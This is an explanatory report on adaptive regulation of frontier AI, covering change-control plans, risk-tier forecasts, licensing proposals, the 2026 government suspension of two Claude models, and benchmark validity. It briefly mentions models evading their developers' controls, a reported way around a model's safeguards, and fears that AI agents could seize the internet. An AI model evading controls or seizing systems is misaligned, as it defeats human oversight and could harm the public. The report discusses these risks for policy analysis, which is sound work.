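The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned changes to AI medical devices in advance. Normally, a company that significantly alters an approved device has to apply to the agency again, which can take months. This process works well for a hip implant but poorly for software that the maker can improve by retraining it on new data. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which covers future changes to a device, and in December 2024 the agency published its final guidance on such plans for AI.

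Take software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The maker lists the specific changes it expects to make, such as retraining the software to read images from a new brand of scanner.
2. For each change it writes a protocol, which sets out the data it will use, how it will retrain the software, and the tests the new version must pass. It might promise to catch at least 92% of strokes in 1,000 scans that the software has never seen, with no more false alarms than before.
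3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application and authorises the device and the plan at the same time.
5. When the maker later retrains the software, it runs the promised tests. If the new version passes, the maker releases it without a new application and keeps the records. If it fails, the maker can't release it under the plan.

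The plan covers only the listed changes, which must keep the device within its intended use. A maker that also wanted the software to detect tumours would generally have to go back to the agency.

The FDA decides what counts as an acceptable update before anyone builds it, so the maker knows the conditions and the agency doesn't have to review every version.

A developer of a general-purpose model would have trouble with almost every step. It can't list the changes that a new round of training will bring. A version that is better at spotting drug allergies might also be better at explaining how to grow a virus, which the developer would not have listed. The developer also has no single set of scans to test the model on. An update can improve the hospital's summaries while making the bank's loan recommendations less fair, so passing a test on one doesn't show that the other is acceptable.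 The FDA's outer limit wouldn't apply either, because a general model has no intended use to stay within.

The method could still work for individual products built on a general-purpose model. The supplier of the hospital's software could get approval for a plan for changing that product, with tests on real patient notes. But the plan would be of little use if the model's developer replaced the underlying model without notice, so the supplier would need a contract that kept the old version available.

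For the model itself, a regulator could list what must not change rather than what may. A developer might agree to run a fixed set of tests for dangerous abilities on each update. It could release any update that scored no more than an agreed amount above the previous version, and would need a full review for any other. This would cover only dangers that already had good tests.

Medicine offers another approach for cases where nobody can list the changes. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes adaptive licensing, in which a regulator approves a drug earlier, but with conditions and for a limited group of patients. The regulator then follows those patients through registries and health records and revises the licence as evidence comes in. This approach might suit a model whose effects nobody can list better than a fixed plan would, if somebody could observe the model's users as closely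 as doctors observe patients.

### From principles to rules

Officials could also start with vague duties and make them precise as they learn. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend this for frontier AI in *From Principles to Rules*. At first the law would mostly require developers to follow high-level principles, such as keeping their systems safe and secure, though it could include some specific rules. Regulators and outside experts would watch closely how companies complied, and governments would urgently build up their own expertise. Over time the requirements would probably become more specific.

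In the early years, for example, the law might only require developers to protect model weights from theft by capable attackers. Examiners would visit each company to see how it did this. After a few years, they might find that one company with a looser system had a model stolen, while every well-protected company prevented any single employee from copying the weights alone. The regulator could then require that safeguard of every developer.

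Schuett and colleagues treat specificity as a matter of degree and consider how specific the rules should be for each of nine safety practices, including model evaluation, security and the labelling of AI-generated material. Their argument fits Kaplow's point that a precise rule is worth writing only if people will use it often. It also suggests that precise rules should draw on the evidence examiners gather as they assess companies under vague standards.

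The paper bases its recommendation on seven assumptions. The first three are that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that safety practices are still young, and that developers are best placed to improve them. It also assumes that developers' interests differ from the public's, that regulators have limited expertise and information, that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. The paper accepts that a more rule-based approach might be better if someone disputes these assumptions.

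The assumption that regulators can judge the results seems the weakest. A regulator that knows too little to write a rule on evaluations may also know too little to notice a bad evaluation. New Zealand gave its builders broad requirements without examiners who could judge the results, and many houses leaked. So close oversight has to start at the same time as the principles, even though governments can usually pass a law faster than they can hire people to apply it.

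The EU has partly taken this approach, with broad duties in the AI Act and more detailed steps in the Code of Practice. Under the Act, formal technical standards are meant to follow, but it is not yet clear that they will arrive on time.

### Forecasting the next risk tier

One commitment in the EU's Code is meant to give officials warning before a rule goes out of date. A company that signs the safety chapter must estimate when it reasonably expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier reached by any of its existing models. It can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and can draw on surveys or forecasts made with other companies. It must also explain its assumptions and how uncertain the estimate is.

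Suppose a developer's best model can help an ordinary criminal with a cyberattack, and its next risk tier covers models that can break into a well-defended company by themselves. If the developer forecasts a 60% chance of reaching that tier within a year, the EU's AI Office can ask whether the safeguards for it are ready, arrange for testers and start revising its guidance. Without the forecast, the office might learn about such a model only a few weeks before release.

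Officials can also check forecasts later. They would learn little from one company's record, since it might pass only one tier in two years. But suppose ten companies each made forecasts for four kinds of risk, and on average gave a 30% chance of passing the next tier within a year. If they did so in 24 of the 40 cases (60%), the AI Office would know that the industry had underestimated how soon it would pass tiers.

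Companies have some reason to forecast late dates, because an early date invites questions about safeguards they haven't built. They also define the tiers, so a company could set the next one so high that its models never approached it. An honest forecast that turns out wrong doesn't break a company's commitment. This is probably the right rule, since penalizing errors would encourage ranges too wide to be useful. The Code's forecasts would improve if the AI Office published the combined results, so that outsiders could see how accurate the forecasts had been.

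### A floor that can rise but not fall

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, combines several of these devices in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its blueprint for a federal law. The law would cover developers that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability.

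Each developer would publish a safety framework covering five areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The regulator would then set minimum standards for all the frameworks and update those standards periodically, drawing on developers' commitments, government testing, independent research and examiners' findings. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard was practical, the regulator could require it of all developers in the next update. The regulator could add areas of risk, but it couldn't summarily remove any of the original five, because they would be in the statute.

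Under the blueprint, the national minimum could be raised but never lowered. This responds to companies loosening their own frameworks, as OpenAI did in 2025. A company could still revise its plan, but never to below that minimum.

A regulator could make a mistake and be unable to undo it. Schrepel argues that a law that allows only tighter rules risks overregulation, and one that allows only looser rules risks regulatory capture. The air-quality reviews tightened some limits and relaxed others. ARI partly addresses the problem by fixing the safety margin and leaving the method open. Better safety science could justify relaxing a technical requirement, provided the public remained at least as safe.

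Revising rules works only if someone can measure the margin of safety. Suppose the 2028 standards require 500 hours of testing by human experts for each model, and by 2030 automated testing finds more flaws in a day. The regulator should then drop the 500-hour requirement. But if nobody can show that the new method leaves the public equally safe, a cautious official will require both, and after a few revisions companies may be doing a good deal of testing that no longer helps anyone.

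The blueprint also covers dangers that arise between reviews. Senior officials could order a company to immediately stop developing or using a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Developers would also report every quarter on how far they had automated their own AI research, and would report any material change within four business days. ARI singles out the ability to automate AI research because it could speed up the development of all other abilities and outpace the review cycle.

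The whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. In its final years, officials would review its parts at staggered dates, and the Government Accountability Office would examine each function before the law expired. An expiration date makes a new law easier to vote for and forces a later Congress to look at the evidence.

The expiry date fits poorly with the floor on standards, though. If Congress passed the law in 2027, the standards couldn't be lowered until 2036, when they could lapse entirely because one chamber hadn't voted on renewal. An industry that opposed them would only have to block a renewal, which is much easier than passing a repeal. Congress could avoid this by keeping the latest standards in force until it voted on whether to renew them.

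### Can companies plan around a changing rule?

Companies often prefer a poor but stable rule to a better one that keeps changing. McCray and colleagues suspect that this is one reason firms don't campaign for regular reviews. Officials also find it harder to enforce a rule that may soon change, since a company can reasonably ask why it should spend millions complying. Schrepel raises the deeper concern that a government able to change its rules at will could enforce them arbitrarily.

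These objections are strongest against unannounced changes. A developer can plan for a new standard on a known date, especially if it knows the standard can't be lowered. Skladany thinks laws with automatic triggers would give companies more certainty, because they could read today what would apply if their models reached a given level. In practice, the alternative to a schedule may also be worse. ARI complains that the US government is already preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria.

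*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) objects more broadly that fast technology doesn't require equally fast lawmaking, and that protecting the future from law matters more than future-proofing law. Planned adaptation doesn't fully answer this objection, because it assumes there should be a special rule to adapt. But a sunset clause at least puts the burden on the rule's supporters to show that the rule still works.

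### Who reopens the rule

Every review gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rules. A large developer can send lawyers and engineers to each one, while a charity may be able to take part in only the first one or two. McCray and colleagues guess that this is why public-interest groups avoid regular reviews. Governments lobby too, as in the long campaign to raise the EU's compute threshold.

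All five successful programmes separated the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule. The clearest case is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses the aircraft. In 1974 cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners, and critics charged that the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House had resisted the board's recommendations. Congress made the board independent the following year. It has since issued more than 10,000 recommendations on all forms of transport, and the authorities have adopted over 80% of them. A similar body for AI could investigate the incidents that developers report without having to defend the rules.

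Separation helps only while it lasts. In 2018 the Environmental Protection Agency's leadership disbanded the panel of particle pollution specialists that advised its outside committee. In 2020 the agency kept its existing standard, and in 2024, under another president, it tightened the yearly limit for fine particles from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9.

ARI focuses on private verifiers, who would join government examiners only once enough qualified firms existed. At that stage each developer would choose one verifier for each area of risk, and later the government would assign a second one in place of its own examiner. Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, and a cap would limit how much of a verifier's income could come from one client. Verifiers and examiners would also rotate. These measures address the main weakness of letting developers choose their own verifiers.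 They wouldn't stop a developer from lobbying the regulator when the standards came up for revision, although the floor would limit what the developer could win.

### Reviews that never happen

American agencies do not consistently carry out the reviews that statutes require, even when the statute sets a schedule. Bennear and Wiener found at least 20 statutes that require reviews at fixed intervals, and at least 20 that require them "periodically" or "from time to time". Officials told them that small budgets and other duties were among the reasons for the inconsistency, and some agencies are reluctant to criticise their own past work.

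The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) gives a political explanation, that institutions prefer to leave existing rules alone because agreement on a rule is so hard to reach. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, partly blame the design of the reviews. Every president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, but the reviews had different aims, such as clearing out obsolete rules or learning how to write better ones, and the institutions in charge often didn't suit the aim.

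A harsher remedy is to make the rule expire if the review is late. The US health department tried this in January 2021 with its SUNSET rule. As the Mercatus Center describes it, the department's regulations would have lapsed unless officials reviewed their effect on small businesses in time. The department later argued that the reviews would cost too much and take staff away from more important work, and it withdrew the rule in 2022 before it took effect. Using this remedy for AI would also release developers from their duties whenever an understaffed regulator missed its deadline.

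Milder measures have a better record. Bennear and Wiener found that agencies are more likely to carry out a review when a statute requires it at a clear interval. The court orders on air pollution suggest that allowing outsiders to sue also helps. ACUS's *Periodic Retrospective Review* (2021) gives practical advice on planning reviews, starting with a list of those the law already requires.

The agencies that do reviews best keep staff and data on the subject continuously, instead of rushing out a report before the deadline. For frontier AI, that would mean permanent officials who could read incident reports, question a developer's forecasts and run their own tests. The government would have to hire them well before the first review was due.

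## Building public capacity first, or requiring approval first

A government can take years to hire and train officials who understand frontier models well enough to review the rules on them. Some people therefore want governments to build that expertise now and delay most restrictions until they know what to restrict. Others want developers to show that a powerful model is safe before they release it, or even before they train it. Both groups accept that nobody knows what the next models will be able to do. They disagree mainly about whether the public or the developer should bear the risk in the meantime.

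### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid overregulating AI in the short term and prepare to regulate it well later. Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank where Bullock is a senior research fellow. Their argument needs four assumptions:

1. Developers might really build "transformative" AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
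2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what good and harm they will cause, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably require some government oversight.
4. Governments will need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the systems exist.

An online preview of Winter and Bullock's essay lists a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will likely outweigh its risks. The published version omits it from the list, though Winter and Bullock still rely on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run. The argument is stronger without the fifth assumption, because someone who expects AI to go badly can also want a competent regulator.

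Winter and Bullock have some sympathy for Thierer's permissionless innovation. They think overregulation of nuclear power probably cost hundreds of thousands of lives, because people kept breathing smoke from other fuels. But hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes as important to armies as nuclear fission, they argue, governments will regulate it whatever libertarians think, and a government that starts late, in a panic and without experts, will probably do it harshly and badly. Winter and Bullock largely concede that this argument has little force against someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology.

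Winter and Bullock also reject the strict precautionary principle, which they think would rule out transformative AI for the foreseeable future. Some scholars defend that principle for extreme risks, arguing that even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that authoritarian states would continue the research anyway. Their answer shows that appeals to infinite harm can't settle the question, but not that AI is as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one.

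A milder alternative is for regulators to predict the dangers and write rules for them in advance. Winter and Bullock think governments are bad at this. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately.

### What governments would build

Most of the proposals in the essay would give officials more information. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety test results and how they protected the models' weights. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes but didn't object to the idea. The department abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

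The two also want stronger protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address those risks. An engineer on another team who noticed that a model was helping testers design a virus might have to rely on older state law. That law protects reports of illegal conduct, and releasing a dangerous model may not be illegal.

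Under one proposal, an agency would define and update which models a law covers. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed the bill, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million.

Hiring is the most important item. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Winter and Bullock think even Britain spends far too little. They suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts the US government could call in during an emergency. They call the strategy radical because they would spend almost without limit on it. Even if a measure had a 95% chance of achieving nothing, they argue, the remaining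 5% chance would justify the spending many times over.

They deliberately don't ask for wider emergency powers because a government might abuse them. They think officials were already doing so in the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, by using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation.

Under this strategy, an agency might see a danger clearly and still have no legal power to stop it until Congress passed a law. By Winter and Bullock's own count, only 27 bills became law in 2023. They also don't specify what evidence should make a government stop preparing and start regulating, though that is probably the decision people will disagree about most.

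### Licensing

The main alternative is to require approval first. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considered licences for releasing frontier models and possibly for developing them. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all 24 endorsed every claim.

A licence to release a model would resemble the approval a drug company needs before it sells a medicine. A licence to develop one is more unusual, but there are precedents. In the United States, people need a special certificate to test an experimental aircraft, and most people who possess certain dangerous germs and toxins have to register, undergo security checks and allow inspections. Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons for requiring approval before release. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and companies use models internally and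 test them on small groups first. Some companies may never release a model and sell only what it produces.

In 2023 they thought that requiring licenses for the models that existed then could be excessive. They would reserve licensing for AI that might cause large-scale harm and that other rules couldn't control. They also warned that a regulator without enough expertise could come under the influence of the companies it licensed, and that compliance costs could protect big companies from new competitors.

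### What a developer would have to prove

Suppose a company wants to train and release a model that is unusually good at biology. Under the 2023 scheme, it might first have to show that it could protect the model from theft, kept a register of incidents and had assessed the risks of the training run. Before release, it would have to show that it had met a set of safety standards. It would test whether the model could help a non-expert make a weapon and whether the model reliably did what its developer intended. Outside experts would also examine the model, and the company would match its safeguards to the risks they found.

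Whether the company or the government has to prove its case matters most when the tests are inconclusive, as Anthropic's were for Claude Opus 4. If a regulator had to prove that Opus 4 would significantly help someone make a biological weapon, it would probably have failed, and the model could have gone on sale with no extra safeguards. If Anthropic had to prove that the model was safe, it would have failed too, unless the stronger safeguards it chose to add satisfied the regulator.

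Supporters of licensing want inconclusive results to count against the developer because it has the model, the records and the engineers, and because nobody can undo an epidemic. The strongest objection is that inconclusive results are common, and some dangers, such as loss of control, have no accepted tests. The standard of proof therefore matters as much as who has to meet it, because a regulator that demanded firm proof would block nearly every new model, while one that accepted a plausible argument might approve nearly all of them.

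### Two proposals for approval

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared AI models to airplanes in a June 2026 essay. Coin Insider (2026) quotes him as writing that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that does "not meet high standards of safety". Anthropic published a more detailed proposal the same month.

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes rules for developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train, provided that their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. Every six months they would publish a report on the remaining risks, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it.

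Anthropic then offers lawmakers a menu of ways to block or deter dangerous models. In one version, a government agency could act on any of these findings:

- the developer hadn't completed the required reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator wasn't independent or qualified;
- the evaluator didn't have enough time or access;
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

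The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already on the market.

The comparison with aviation is loose. A manufacturer can't put a new airliner into passenger service until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified it, whereas under Anthropic's framework a developer could release a model unless the agency stepped in. One of the optional limits would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk if the developer and an evaluator, even a lenient one, both found the model acceptable. Anthropic recognises that companies might shop for lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

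ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* is much stricter. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, wants to turn the government's AI testing institute, now called CAISI, into a regulator with a board that could shut down dangerous models. The regulator would issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need the first to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, and other developers would need the second to build applications on that model. Cloud providers and data centres with computing power above 10^17 operations a second would need the third.

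The licensing threshold for data centres is only about 100 chips like Nvidia's H100, so the regulator would have to license many ordinary data centres along with the few that could train a frontier model.

ControlAI would also ban outright any AI that surpasses humans at general tasks, and any AI system that improves or develops other AI systems. Winter and Bullock mention that engineers at some leading companies already report that AI writes most of the code for the next generation of models. If read strictly, ControlAI's ban would end that practice, so for those companies the proposal would be closer to a halt on development than a licensing requirement.

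### If the danger arrives early or late

Invented numbers help show when building capacity is the better choice. Suppose AI will gain a dangerous ability, such as giving reliable help with an engineered virus, in either three years or fifteen. The government can require approval now, build capacity now and regulate once the danger becomes clear, or wait. The table gives the total cost of each choice in billions of dollars, including public spending, lost products and damage.

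| Policy | Danger in 3 years | Danger in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Require approval now | 25 | 50 |
| Build capacity, regulate later | 45 | 5 |
| Wait | 200 | 0 |

Requiring approval costs more if the danger is far off, because it delays harmless products for longer. Building capacity costs $5 billion, plus another $40 billion if the danger comes soon and does damage before the prepared officials can respond. Waiting costs nothing if the danger comes late, on the generous assumption that the government notices in time to prepare.

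Let *p* be the chance that the danger arrives in three years. The expected cost, in billions of dollars, is 50 − 25*p* for the approval rule, 5 + 40*p* for building capacity and 200*p* for waiting. If *p* is 30%, the costs are $42.5 billion, $17 billion and $60 billion. Building capacity is cheapest whenever *p* is between about 3% and 69%. Winter and Bullock's strategy therefore suits people who disagree about the future. Someone who puts the chance at 10% and someone who puts it at 60% should both want to pay for capacity.

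This result depends on the capacity being ready in time. Suppose the new agency takes five years to become useful and the danger arrives in three. The country then pays $5 billion for the agency and still suffers the full $200 billion of damage. If the delay were known in advance, building the agency would always cost $5 billion more than waiting, and the approval rule would be cheapest whenever *p* was above about 22%.

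Nobody would know in advance whether the agency would be ready in time. If *p* is 30%, building capacity beats the approval rule only if the agency has at least a 47% chance of being ready. Each ten-percentage-point increase in that chance would save an expected $4.8 billion, nearly the cost of the whole programme, so there is a good argument for paying what it takes to hire quickly.

But an approval rule also needs capable officials from its first day. The $25 billion in the table depends on officials being able to tell a sound application from a bad one. If they can't, and they approve enough dangerous models to raise that figure to $100 billion, the rule's expected cost at a 30% chance becomes $65 billion, which is worse than waiting.

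People disagree about how soon the danger might arrive. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Amodei called on the industry in September 2026 to slow down. He feared that AI agents acting together might seize the whole internet within a year, perhaps within six months. If he is right, an agency that starts hiring in 2027 will be too late. Winter and Bullock's ten years would leave time to build one properly.

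### Who could stop a model

American proposals differ in what the government could do once it thought a model was dangerous.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Nobody; CAISI tests each model but can't block it |
| Grounds | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion | None |
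| Duration | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Up to the judge | Developers can release the model once CAISI's deadline passes |

The bill pending in the U.S. House of Representatives gives the Secretary the most power. If the Secretary orders a company to suspend a model on 1 March, the order takes effect at once, and the company has ten days to ask for a hearing. If it asks on 11 March, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by 10 April. There, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. Even if the Secretary succeeds, the order lapses on 15 April unless a final order has replaced it. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

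The company can't challenge the first order in court until a final one is issued, unless it argues that the law itself is unconstitutional. If one model brought in half of Anthropic's $17 billion in quarterly revenue, a 45-day suspension would cost the company about $4 billion in revenue. The bill provides some protection against misuse by requiring each order to state what would end it and requiring the Secretary to publish final orders, with redactions.

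An order can also cover the company's own use of the model and any new model trained largely on its outputs. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

Under Anthropic's draft, which Politico reported on in October 2026, the government would have to persuade a judge before it could stop anything. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. CNA reports that Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from a hostile administration, but even a fast court takes time, and a stolen or escaped model could do a lot of harm in the meantime. Anthropic's June framework suggested a compromise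 in which the agency could act first, but its order would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set period.

OpenAI's blueprint, also published in June, would make every frontier developer submit its models to CAISI before release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision review for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that CAISI couldn't block a release, and that a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. So the testing would matter only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up with every release. OpenAI relies on liability to make companies act on bad results, but the blueprint gives only a general principle and leaves the legal standard to Congress.

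Khan's other main worry is the order of events. The blueprint would replace state laws such as SB 53 with federal rules, some of which depend on tests that nobody has developed yet. If Congress cancelled the state laws before those tests existed, developers might face no working rules for several years. Winter and Bullock make a similar argument against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in 2025.

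All three proposals set either a high threshold for stopping a model or none. A commentary on the FRONTIER Act, *Congress moves at tech pace*, notes that officials would learn about thefts, deceptions and losses of control that had hurt nobody, but could suspend a model only over a very large danger. The Secretary might therefore see repeated near misses at a company and still lack grounds for an order.

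### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the US government stopped the release of a frontier model without using any of these procedures. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to new models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) puts the access period at up to 30 days. The National Security Agency would run classified tests, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), and the order disclaims any power to require licences.

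Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this extension of export controls unprecedented. The letter covered access by any foreign national anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all its customers.

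The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a way around the safeguards. If true, this would be serious. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, and an earlier Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. Someone who got past Fable's safeguards might have been able to find such flaws and use them in attacks. Officials may also have had good reasons not to publish the method.

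Even so, outsiders couldn't judge whether the response was reasonable. The government hadn't published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes, or any test that the models had failed. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. The Commerce Department ended its directive against Anthropic on 30 June, and the two models were available again the next day.

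Critics disagreed about what had gone wrong. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, thought the government had overreacted to predictable problems because it had neither hired experts nor prepared. PYMNTS quotes him describing an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding what to approve. His criticism is close to Winter and Bullock's warning in April that an unprepared government would regulate clumsily. Anthropic didn't object to the government having the power to block a model. In a statement reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it said it wanted Congress to create that power by statute, with a transparent process "grounded in technical facts".

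The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes any compulsory approval. It argues that whoever holds such a power will eventually use it for political ends, and that developers already let CAISI test their models voluntarily. The June events support the first argument better than the second, because the government bypassed the existing voluntary system within days.

The FRONTIER Act might not prevent a repeat. It would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But a future administration could give a different reason, such as a foreign government's access to the model, and argue that the procedure didn't apply. Congress could close this gap by applying the procedure to any restriction based on a model's capabilities.

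The voluntary framework has done little to make the criteria clearer. Officials reportedly finished it in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In June, they had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Winter and Bullock want a larger CAISI, but more staff would do little for public trust if the White House could keep CAISI's findings secret.

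American lawmakers have often tried to protect regulators from such pressure by putting them under a bipartisan commission whose members serve staggered terms, which is the design ControlAI proposes. That protection now looks weak. A reader replying to an article by Bullock (2026) pointed out that on 29 June the Supreme Court ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the president can now remove at will. The president could probably remove the members of a new AI commission in the same way.

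## Whether the capabilities that matter can be measured

An agency with the power to stop a model has to find out whether the model is dangerous, and the other kinds of rule depend on the same knowledge. Safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, and a forecast of the next risk tier is of little use unless someone can tell when a model has reached it. Compute thresholds avoid this problem only because they measure the computation used to train a model instead of its capabilities.

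Most tests of AI capabilities are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Researchers have begun to examine the benchmarks themselves, using methods that psychologists developed to measure traits nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

### What a test of cyber capability would have to show

Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that can break into a well-defended company without human help. The regulator adopts a benchmark of 200 known software flaws. For each flaw, the model has to write a program that exploits it on an isolated computer, and its score is the percentage of programs that work. The law applies to models that score at least 80%.

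This test needs construct validity, meaning that its scores must support claims about the ability people care about. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of evidence for this validity, four of which would matter most to this regulator.

Content validity means that the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability. A real break-in also involves finding a way in, tricking an employee out of a password, moving through the network and copying data out unnoticed. Suppose one model exploits 90% of the flaws but manages each of those four steps half the time. If the steps are independent, it completes about 6% of its attacks. Another model that exploits 60% of the flaws and manages each of the other steps 95% of the time completes about 49%, yet the law would cover only the first model.

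Convergent validity means a test's scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability. If professional testers tried the same models on a practice network and their ranking differed greatly from the first test's, at least one of the two tests would be measuring something other than that ability.

Discriminant validity also requires the scores to differ from scores on tests of other abilities. If the cyber benchmark ranked models in the same order as a maths exam, the regulator would be measuring general ability rather than cyber skill.

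A test has predictive validity if its scores predict what happens later. After a year, the regulator could check whether models that scored above 80% had played a larger part in real attacks than models that scored 70%. This check is possible for cyberattacks because criminals attack companies every day, but it is close to impossible for engineered epidemics.

Chance also affects test scores. With 200 tasks, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so the regulator couldn't reliably tell a model that scores 78% from one that scores 82%.

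### How 445 benchmarks hold up

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, an AI model narrowed them to 522, and 29 experts then selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The experts answered 21 questions about each one.

About 78% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. More than a quarter took at least some of their questions from whatever data was easy to get, which can bias a test in ways that are hard to spot. For example, a maths exam taken without calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score on its questions doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

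Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. So for most benchmarks, readers can't tell whether a gap of a few points reflects a real difference in capability.

When a second expert coded a sample of 46 papers from the review, the two coders agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review also stops at 2024 and covers only published research, so it leaves out the tests for dangerous abilities that developers and governments run in private.

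### Tests with the wrong label

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested convergence and discrimination directly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety properties such as bias. They dropped four benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together and four because of problems with the answer format, then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models.

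Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing often ranked models differently. For tests of bias, and for tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, the correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was frequently near zero or negative. If a law only required developers to "test for bias", the result would depend heavily on which test each developer picked.

Capability benchmarks for knowledge and for reasoning ranked the models in much the same order, as if they were measuring the same thing. Desai and colleagues also found that a single ability predicted answers to individual questions about as well as two separate abilities did.

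Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what they are named for. In BBQ, a test of bias, one question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

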